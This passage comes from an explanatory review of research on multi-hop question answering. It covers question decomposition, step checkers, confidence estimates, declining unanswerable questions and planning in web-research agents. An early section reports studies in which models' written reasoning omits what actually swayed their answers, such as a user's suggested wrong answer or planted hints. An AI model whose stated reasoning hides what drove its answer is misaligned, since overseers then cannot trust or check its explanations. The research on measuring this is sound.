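Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used two of those tests to compare three ways of prompting a model with the same base as Claude 1.3:

- In chain of thought, the model reasons freely, step by step, and then answers.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes a sub-question, answers it, writes the next one, and so on, all in one context.
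- In factored decomposition, it first lists its sub-questions, then answers each in a separate context that doesn't contain the original question. It can edit the remaining sub-questions as answers come in. A final call sees the original question and all the sub-answers.

Factored decomposition uses a plan that can be revised, while chain-of-thought decomposition goes one step at a time. Neither method searches for information. The experiments used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, including 300 yes/no questions from HotpotQA.

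In the truncation test, the researchers cut off the reasoning after each step and asked for an answer. If the model already gave its final answer after one step, it probably didn't need the rest. In the corruption test, the model put a mistake into one step, rewrote everything after it, and answered again. In a third test, the researchers added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They never saw the model mention this suggestion in its reasoning, so a fall in accuracy meant the reasoning left out something that had influenced the answer.

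| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| Truncation score (higher means the model needed more of its reasoning) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

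Factored decomposition was the most faithful on all three tests, but it got about 50 more questions wrong than chain of thought. Sometimes the model generated a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, then repeated it after failing to get an answer. Factored decomposition still scored above the 79.7% achieved with no written reasoning.

Chain-of-thought decomposition, which uses sub-questions but answers them in a single context, was much more sensitive to planted mistakes than ordinary chain of thought, but it was also more easily swayed by a user's wrong suggestion. Most of the protection against suggestions probably came from answering the sub-questions in separate contexts, which didn't include the suggestion. The experiment changed the planning and the contexts together, so it doesn't show that writing the sub-questions first makes reasoning more faithful.

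The 33.6% may also understate how much the model relied on its sub-answers, because a planted mistake doesn't always change the final answer. For example, one question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, and the model wrote 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore. If a planted mistake changed 1996 to 1998, a model that relied entirely on its sub-answers would still answer yes.

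When a model's reasoning is faithful, meaning that its answer depends on every step, an unnoticed mistake is more likely to make the answer wrong.

### Are reasoning models more faithful?

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that reasoning models are more faithful than comparable models that don't reason first, but still far from perfectly faithful. The usual test plants a hint in the question and checks whether the output acknowledges the hint when the model follows it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's output did so 74.8% of the time, compared with 39% in an earlier study by a different Chen and colleagues. However, the newer test used more obvious hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

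These results confirm that a model's stated reasoning can still leave out what shaped its answer. They don't show whether sub-questions help, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 decomposition experiment on a reasoning model.

In a search system, the program can enforce some of the links between steps. When it copies Cleopatra IV's name from the first sub-answer into the second query, that sub-answer affects what the system reads next. But the model that writes the final answer can still ignore the record of these steps.

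### Can a program check each sub-answer?

The simplest check is whether the retrieved passages contain the needed fact. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) describes a language model that is given a sub-question and the passages retrieved so far, but not the expected answer, and judges whether the passages are enough to answer the sub-question. Its judgments matched people's on 92% of 200 examples. In the failed Antiochus run, such a check could have shown that no passage named Cleopatra IV's father.

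Checking what the model concluded from the passages is harder. In *StepGap*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with a smaller model that decides whether one text implies another. Together, the two models look for steps that contradict the evidence, rely on irrelevant evidence, or claim more than the evidence supports. Ideally, they would flag "The mother was Cleopatra IV" as claiming too much, because the passage shows only that she could have been the mother.

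On 181 human-labelled steps from runs by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, StepGap caught 73% of the unsupported steps, and 71% of the steps it flagged were unsupported. That precision depends on the high error rate in these runs, where well over half of the steps were unsupported. The published figures imply that StepGap also flagged about 40% of the sound steps. If a better system took 1,000 steps and 100 were unsupported, StepGap would catch 73 of them at the same rates and raise about 360 false alarms, so only about one flag in six would be right.

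Scores for whole questions can be misleading. Because most of the answers were wrong, a version of the checker that flagged nearly every step scored 91.4 F1 at spotting questions with wrong answers, compared with 81.2 for StepGap. Ji and colleagues also write that StepGap flagged 56 of 69 questions with wrong answers and 12 of 13 with right ones, but those counts give the scores listed for a rival checker, so they may not be StepGap's. A flag on a right answer isn't necessarily a false alarm, because the answer may have come from a guess or a memorized fact that the passages didn't support.

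### Does checking make wrong answers rarer?

In *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), a second model checks each step before the first model continues, and suggests a correction if it finds a mistake. The researchers tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. All the necessary passages came with the questions, so the models did no searching.

| Checker | Average accuracy |
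|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| The model checks its own steps | 75.2% |
| Separate trained checker | 85.6% |

A separate checker raised scores considerably, while self-checking slightly lowered the average. But the separate checker was trained on 11,500 examples built from the same benchmarks' training questions, and the self-checking models had no such training. The five models scored between 67% and 81% without the checker and between 84% and 86% with it, so the checker may have been solving part of the task itself. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 85.4% to 77.9% when the checker could explain mistakes but not suggest fixes.

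Newer models gained less from the checker. On 300 questions, it raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 85.0% to 88.0% (nine more correct answers) and GPT-5.4 mini's from 86.7% to 90.0% (ten more). On the MuSiQue part of that test, GPT-5.4 mini got two fewer right with the checker.

A checker can also supply rewards during training. Ji and colleagues used StepGap this way and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average exact match from 32.1% to 35.4% over three training runs. The same rewards lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 28.1% to 25.4%.

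### Can a system tell which step it is unsure of?

Another way to find a weak step is to repeat it and see whether the answer changes. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, had Llama-3.1-70B answer each sub-question ten times for every earlier answer it might follow. They then combined the results:

P(final answer) = sum over earlier answers of P(earlier answer) × P(final answer, given that earlier answer)

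Suppose a system names Cleopatra IV as Antiochus X's mother in seven of ten runs and her sister, Cleopatra Selene, in the other three. If it then names Ptolemy VIII as the father of Cleopatra IV in 90% of runs and of Cleopatra Selene in 80%, its confidence in him is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.87. Its confidence in the mother is only 0.7, but readers won't see that doubt unless the system reports a separate figure for each step.

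On MuSiQue, a correct sub-answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 74% of the time. When the final answer was wrong, the least confident step was the first one to go wrong in 70% of cases. Picking a step at random would find the first error about 40% of the time on MuSiQue's mix of two- to four-hop questions, so the improvement is useful but not dramatic.

For final answers, combining the steps gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 79.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for sampling the whole chain of thought ten times. Asking the model to state its confidence did worse, at 68.6%. The advantage of combining steps disappeared both on four-hop questions and with Qwen3-32B.

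Liu and colleagues also gave the system correct sub-questions and the correct links between them. When Llama supplied the links and got some wrong, answer F1 fell from 65.7 to 59.9 on the affected questions. A planner's confidence may not reveal such mistakes. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (2026), the planner's confidence predicted wrong answers about as well as chance on one of two benchmarks.

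### Do systems decline when one step has no answer?

A sub-question with no supported answer is an obvious place to stop. The system in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) declines to answer if it has used up its searches, key parts of the question still lack support, and new results have mostly stopped helping.

Most models don't do this reliably by themselves. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 multi-hop questions. Each had one step that was unanswerable, either because nobody knows the fact or because the question assumes something false or leaves out a necessary detail. The models could search up to eight times. Their thinking modes were off, and they weren't told that they could decline to answer. This table shows four of the models.

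| Model | Declined for the right reason, no search | Declined for the right reason, with search | Answered anyway, with search | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |

Qwen3.5-397B did best of the ten models and was the only one that declined correctly more often with search than without. Across the models, search turned 20% to 67% of correct refusals into answers. Searching for the later hops may make a model more likely to finish the chain. When a model did decline, it nearly always gave the right reason.

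Every model did better when the unanswerable step came last. Qwen3.5-397B correctly declined to answer 55% of those questions, but only 30% when the first step was unanswerable. The Antiochus question poses a similar difficulty, since its uncertain first step leads to an ordinary question about somebody's father. Requiring a planner to record each answer with its source might expose the problem sooner, but Xie and colleagues didn't test this.

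The benchmark has no answerable questions, so it can't measure how often these models decline to answer when they shouldn't. Turning thinking on might not help much. Xie and colleagues note that *AbstentionBench* (2025) found no reliable improvement from training models to reason.

### How well can automatic judges find an agent's mistakes?

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an agent's goal, plan and actions separately (GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action). It uses several language-model judges with different instructions, rather than asking one to find everything wrong with a run. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4, prompted as six different judges, reviewed 59 runs by web research agents in which experts had labelled 281 errors.

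Together, the six judges found 95% of the errors and located 86%. A single judge that looked for everything found 55% and located 49%. Of the 14 errors that all six judges missed, 11 were minor and none were among the most serious.

| Judge | Labelled errors of its own kind that it caught | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | 71% | 70% |
| Plan adherence | 89% | 86% |
| Tool selection | 97% | 87% |
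| Tool calling | 97% | 73% |
| Logical consistency | 83% | 88% |
| Execution efficiency | 93% | 36% |

The judge of plan quality missed the largest share of the errors in its area, though there were only 14. It was also the least consistent when it scored the same run again. The judge of logical consistency caught 95% of the serious errors in its area but only 59% of the minor ones.

Human graders decided whether a judge's comments matched a labelled error, and they may have been generous. They counted 97% of the errors as caught by the tool-calling judge, while an automatic grader counted 79%. The published precision figures appear to cover only the labelled errors, so they don't show how often the judges flag a correct step.

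### Is the plan what makes checking possible?

Separate sub-answers make mistakes easier to locate, and a good checker that acts on the mistakes it finds can make wrong answers less common. Neither benefit depends much on writing the sub-questions in advance. StepGap and SAFE both check chains written one step at a time, so a step-by-step agent that records a sub-answer and a source after every search would be just as easy to check.

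A plan gives people an extra chance to spot a missing hop, before the system has searched for anything. But the people and models that Balepur and colleagues tested were poor at choosing the more helpful of two plans. For now, checking the answers to a plan's sub-questions afterwards is more useful than approving the plan at the start.

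## Do the strongest current models still gain from an explicit plan?

Nobody seems to have published a test that removes only the planning stage from one of the strongest models of late 2026. The trained search agents that gained about three points from planning had 3 to 14 billion parameters. A much stronger reasoning model may list the sub-questions in its working without being asked, which could make a separate planning stage redundant. The closest evidence comes from leading models of 2025 and cheaper models of 2026, and much of it concerns tasks other than answering questions.

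### How well do the strongest systems do at web research?

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. One of them starts from a role-playing-game supplement published in 1993. A searcher has to find which of its authors wrote a children's book in 2015, identify the radio programme of that author's father, and give the year the programme's station first broadcast. The station is WVIK, which first broadcast in 1980.

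Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HTN-Orchestrate*, list BrowseComp scores for leading models as of October 2026, citing the companies that developed them.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.4% |

Scores were far lower a year earlier. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 12.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a plain step-by-step loop and cited 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research. Some of the systems in the table may write plans, but there are no scores for the same systems without plans, so we can't tell how much of this progress came from planning. The companies may also have used different search tools and budgets.

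### What does planning add when the search limit stays the same?

Liu and colleagues removed the planning stage from BATS, a web-research agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The full agent first sorts the clues in a question into those that could produce candidate answers and those that are better for checking them. It then keeps a tree-shaped to-do list, marks each item as done, failed or partly done, and adds or drops branches according to how many searches remain. A separate stage checks the proposed answer against each clue. Every version could use its search and page-browsing tools up to 100 times each per question.

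| Version | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 18.7% | 39.1% | 23.0% |
| Without planning | 17.0% | 34.6% | 20.0% |
| Without checking | 15.4% | 37.7% | 22.0% |
| Without either | 14.6% | 32.9% | 21.5% |

Planning added between 1.7 and 4.5 points, similar to the gain for small trained agents. That is about 22 more correct answers on BrowseComp, 13 on the Chinese benchmark and 6 on HLE-Search. The HLE-Search gain could easily be chance, since removing both planning and checking gave a higher score than removing only planning.

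Agents with the same search limit don't necessarily search the same amount. With the same limit of 100, the plain Gemini agent averaged 14 searches and opened between one and two pages before it answered or gave up. Telling that agent how much of its budget was left raised its BrowseComp score from 12.6% to 14.6%, about as much as planning added to BATS. Part of the benefit of a to-do list could therefore come from keeping the agent working rather than from better sub-questions.

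### Is it better to divide the research among several agents?

In some systems, a lead agent splits a question into parts and assigns them to other agents. Deng and colleagues compared four designs on all of BrowseComp, using the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in each.

| Design | How it works | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One agent searches step by step | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek Harness | One agent also has a command line and a file editor | 80.3% |
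| Agent Team | A lead agent sends out helpers and combines their reports | 87.3% |
| HTN-Orchestrate | A planner keeps a tree of sub-tasks, each with its own team | 89.7% |

The lead agent scored 13.4 points above ReAct, but the comparison didn't control for the amount of searching. In a sample of 200 questions, HTN-Orchestrate used an average of 23 workers per question, and a single ReAct agent does far less searching. Nobody tested what ReAct would score if it ran many times and chose its best answer. Changing the program around a single agent, without adding a planner, raised the score by 6.4 points.

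The planner in HTN-Orchestrate waits for earlier results before it splits a later sub-task. For the question about the radio station, it first had workers identify the supplement and its four authors, then wrote a sub-task to check which of them had written a children's book in 2015. A version that planned everything at the start had to search separately for children's authors who had worked on role-playing games, then compare the two lists. Both versions found the right answer, but the one that planned everything at the start needed five sub-tasks instead of four.

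On the sample of 200 questions, planning everything at the start lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 90.5%, or three fewer correct answers, and raised the median time from 25 to 30 minutes. Removing the ability to rebuild a failed plan lowered the number of correct answers by five, as did giving each sub-task to one agent instead of a team. These differences are too small to rank the parts of the system. They do suggest that a fairly strong model loses little accuracy by planning at the start, as long as it can rebuild the plan later.

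The loss can be larger when a system can't revise its plan. *DAGent* (2026) describes a research agent that extends its plan after judging the evidence so far. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, it scored 47.3%. A version that wrote a full plan and patched it when necessary scored 42.0%, and one that never revised its initial plan scored 33.3%. The drops on two other benchmarks were similar. However, the paper tests its training method on Qwen3-8B, and a system that can't replan probably also searches less.

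When researchers do equalize some of the computation, dividing the work looks less useful. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) describes tests in which every system had the same number of thinking tokens, meaning those spent on intermediate reasoning. Across several families of models, single agents did as well as or better than multi-agent systems, a category in which the paper includes planners. The paper bases its explanation on a theorem called the data processing inequality. In the case of a helper that reads some evidence E and writes a report R from it, the theorem gives

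I(A; R) ≤ I(A; E)

where A is the correct answer and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The report can't reveal more about the answer than the evidence did, and it may reveal less, for example by dropping the "perhaps" before Cleopatra IV's name.

The theorem doesn't account for how well a model uses what it reads. A single agent with hundreds of pages in its context may overlook the one that matters, and a short report could then be more useful than the full evidence. Giving systems equal numbers of thinking tokens is also different from giving them equal numbers of searches, so these tests don't settle whether lead agents help with web research.

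Extra structure can also waste a limited budget. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, a 2026 paper on budget-aware search, arranging an agent's work as a tree of alternatives made a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model less accurate unless the system also estimated which branches were promising. Without those estimates, it spread its budget across unproductive branches.

### Do agents follow the plans they write?

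A plan can't help much if the agent ignores it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents follow their plans, using three open models released in 2026: Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.6-35B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tasks were household chores in ALFWorld, actions on websites in Mind2Web and WebArena, and repairs to real software in SWE-bench Verified. None of these tasks is question answering, so the results are only indirect evidence about multi-hop search.

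The researchers defined four planning modes:

- Predefined: the agent writes a complete plan and carries it out unchanged.
- Sequential: the agent takes one step at a time and may revise the rest of the plan after each.
- Hierarchical: the agent splits the task into goals and smaller sub-goals, and hands these to workers.
- Search: the agent writes up to four rival plans and carries out each one, and a language model picks the best result. (This has nothing to do with searching for information.)

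Each model first chose a mode and wrote a plan, which was then given to an ordinary ReAct agent as part of its instructions. The agent was free to ignore the plan. This table shows how often it carried out all the checkable steps in the planned order, with extra actions allowed in between.

| Benchmark | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5% | 23.7% | 27.4% |
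| Mind2Web | 28.2% | 36.1% | 44.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1% | 23.5% | 25.4% |
| WebArena | 61.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |

The agents were less likely to follow longer plans. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Two-hop questions need shorter plans than these, but BrowseComp questions may need plans this long.

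The exact percentages are uncertain because it is hard to judge whether an agent followed a plan. A program made the judgments. On 100 ALFWorld runs, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35. An agent that skipped an unnecessary step also counted as departing from its plan.

Giving the agent a plan made little difference to its success. Compared with plain ReAct, planning raised the score in six of the twelve model-benchmark combinations and lowered it in the other six, for an average gain of 0.7 points.

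The researchers then wrote a separate program for each mode to force the agent to work in that mode. The next table shows each model's success rate, averaged over the four benchmarks with equal weight.

| How the agent worked | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 15.2% | 27.2% | 33.4% |
| ReAct with a plan in its instructions | 15.7% | 28.4% | 33.8% |
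| Predefined mode | 30.0% | 31.3% | 33.7% |
| Sequential mode | 30.0% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Hierarchical mode | 33.8% | 36.7% | 46.5% |
| Search mode | 27.5% | 43.0% | 48.9% |

A fixed plan that the program enforced nearly doubled Gemma's average, helped Qwen by 4 points and did almost nothing for DeepSeek, which had the best average without a plan. We would expect this if stronger models already do the work of a simple plan on their own. But the comparison covers only three models, and most of Gemma's gain came from ALFWorld, where it rose from 11.2% to 51.5%. Gemma may just have had trouble with the plain ReAct loop on those tasks.

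The hierarchical and search modes helped all three models, including DeepSeek. They also used more tokens than the other methods.

### Why run plain ReAct three times?

An agent that makes several attempts and keeps the best one should do better even if its plans are worthless. The search mode carried out 3.35 plans per task on average, so comparing it with a single ReAct run gives it an unfair advantage. For two of the models, Oota and colleagues therefore ran plain ReAct three times on each task and had the same judge choose among the results.

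| Model and benchmark | ReAct once | ReAct three times, best chosen | Search mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, ALFWorld | 44.0% | 52.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, Mind2Web | 5.8% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek, SWE-bench | 38.4% | 41.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek, WebArena | 45.5% | 45.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 53.5% | 66.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen, Mind2Web | 4.2% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| Qwen, SWE-bench | 17.9% | 30.4% | 29.6% |
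| Qwen, WebArena | 33.2% | 38.6% | 57.7% |

Extra attempts can account for all of Qwen's 11.7-point gain on SWE-bench in the search mode, because the control, three plain attempts, did slightly better. The same is true of DeepSeek's smaller gain on SWE-bench, where plain attempts scored 41.0% and the search mode scored 40.0%.

On ALFWorld and WebArena, the search mode kept a lead of 13 to 39 points. Some of that lead may come from the judge failing to pick a successful plain attempt. On WebArena, at least one of DeepSeek's three plain attempts succeeded on 59.4% of tasks, more than the search mode's 58.0%. On ALFWorld, however, a perfect choice among the plain attempts would have given DeepSeek only 60.0%, compared with 91.8% for the search mode. Writing rival plans evidently helped a great deal on ALFWorld.

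The hierarchical mode had no control designed for it. It beat the three plain attempts on SWE-bench, scoring 44.2% with DeepSeek and 33.0% with Qwen, but the comparison did not control for the number of tokens used.

Most of the comparisons of lead agents and planners on web research lack a control like this. For example, HTN-Orchestrate's advantage over ReAct could shrink if the ReAct agent made several attempts at each question.

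The models were also poor at choosing a mode. Randomly reassigning their choices among the tasks would have given about the same success rate, so they showed no detectable ability to match the mode to the task. Letting the models think before choosing didn't reliably help, and on ALFWorld it lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 72.1% to 65.6%. A reasoning model may therefore be able to plan but unable to identify which tasks need a plan.

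### How far ahead can a strong model plan?

The *Agent Planning Benchmark* measures planning by having a language model judge whether each plan would work, without carrying it out. The tasks involve choosing and using software tools, and the strongest models tested date from late 2025.

In one part of the benchmark, the model writes a whole plan at the start. In another, it receives a partly completed task, with the result of every action so far, and predicts the next one, two or three actions. The first two columns of numbers below cover the same 300 tasks.

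| Model | Whole plan | Next action | Next two | Next three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 87.3% | 77.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 86.3% | 83.7% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.3% | 87.0% | 81.3% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.7% | 74.3% | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 73.7% | 59.0% | 40.0% |

All five models did much worse when they had to predict three actions, but mostly because all three predictions had to be right. GPT-5 got one action right 87.3% of the time, so the p^n formula gives 66.6% for three, and it scored 67.3%. GPT-4o's expected and actual scores were both 40.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about six points above the formula. There is little sign that later actions were harder to predict because the model hadn't seen the results of earlier ones.

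The benchmark doesn't show that working step by step with feedback produces more correct results than writing a whole plan in advance. The step-by-step score was 34 points higher on average across all 12 models tested, but it covers a single action that follows a correct history, while a whole plan has to get every step right. If a task took ten actions and any mistake caused failure, an agent with GPT-5's 87.3% success rate per action would complete the task only 26% of the time.

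The gap between whole plans and next actions was 46 points for GPT-4o, but 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models are much better at writing a complete plan without feedback, which makes planning in advance less risky for them, but this doesn't show that they need to do it.

Even GPT-5 planned less reliably when irrelevant tools were added to the list it could choose from. The share of correct whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while the share of correct next actions fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%.

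The researchers also tested three weaker models, GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without a plan. On ToolSandbox, which tests the use of software tools in conversation, planning changed the score by −1.6 to +2.9 points out of 100. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, it raised the average reward by 0.02 to 0.11 out of 1. Revising the plan after a critique from Gemini 3 Pro added another 3.4 to 5.5 points on ToolSandbox and 0.03 to 0.07 on τ²-bench. This extra gain could come from the stronger model's help as much as from planning.

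### Do stronger models outgrow planning?

One view is that an explicit plan helps models that lose track of the question, and that better models stop needing one. The opposing view is that a plan becomes more useful as models improve, because better models take on longer tasks, where losing track is more likely. The table lists the predictions that follow from each view.

| View | Prediction | Evidence so far |
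|---|---|---|
| Models outgrow planning | Gains shrink as models get stronger | Mostly supports it for simple plans, but only in small and mid-sized models |
| Models outgrow planning | One agent does as well as a planner and helpers with equal resources | Supports it for equal thinking tokens, but not tested for equal searches |
| Longer tasks need planning | Gains grow with the length of the task | Mixed |
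| Longer tasks need planning | Dividing the work helps when there is too much evidence for one context | Not tested with equal budgets |

Two results support the first prediction. The fixed plans helped Gemma far more than DeepSeek, and the small search agents gained less as their size increased. But a newer model can still have a particular weakness that a plan fixes. In Otani and colleagues' experiment, planning greatly helped Gemini-3-Flash on two database benchmarks because it kept the model from repeating failed searches.

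Evidence is mixed on whether planning helps more as tasks get longer. Oota and colleagues found that the advantage of the hierarchical and search modes grew on longer ALFWorld and WebArena tasks. Both plain ReAct and ReAct with a plan in its instructions got much worse on long ALFWorld tasks, so the plan had to control what the agent did, not just appear in its instructions. Otani and colleagues found no overall advantage for either planning or step-by-step search on longer chains.

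Both views could be right about different tasks. Under the simple assumptions given earlier, a plan is worth writing only if its chance of being right is higher than the model's chance of choosing every query well one at a time. For a four-hop question, that meant the plan had to be right more than 68% of the time. For a stronger model that chooses each query well 99% of the time, the threshold is 96%, so there is almost nothing to gain. Over 50 steps, though, the same model would choose every query well only 61% of the time, and a plan could help again.

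A 50-step plan is also much harder to get right than a four-step one, especially when later steps depend on what the earlier ones find. The calculation therefore supports planning on long tasks only if the model can write very good long plans or revise them along the way, as HTN-Orchestrate and *DAGent* do.

Testing this on the strongest models will be difficult, because removing the planning stage doesn't stop a reasoning model from planning. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran as a plain ReAct agent with a high level of reasoning, and it may have listed sub-questions in its reasoning before the first search. Comparing that agent with a planning system therefore measures the value of writing the plan down and building a program around it, which could be close to zero if the model already plans well in its reasoning.
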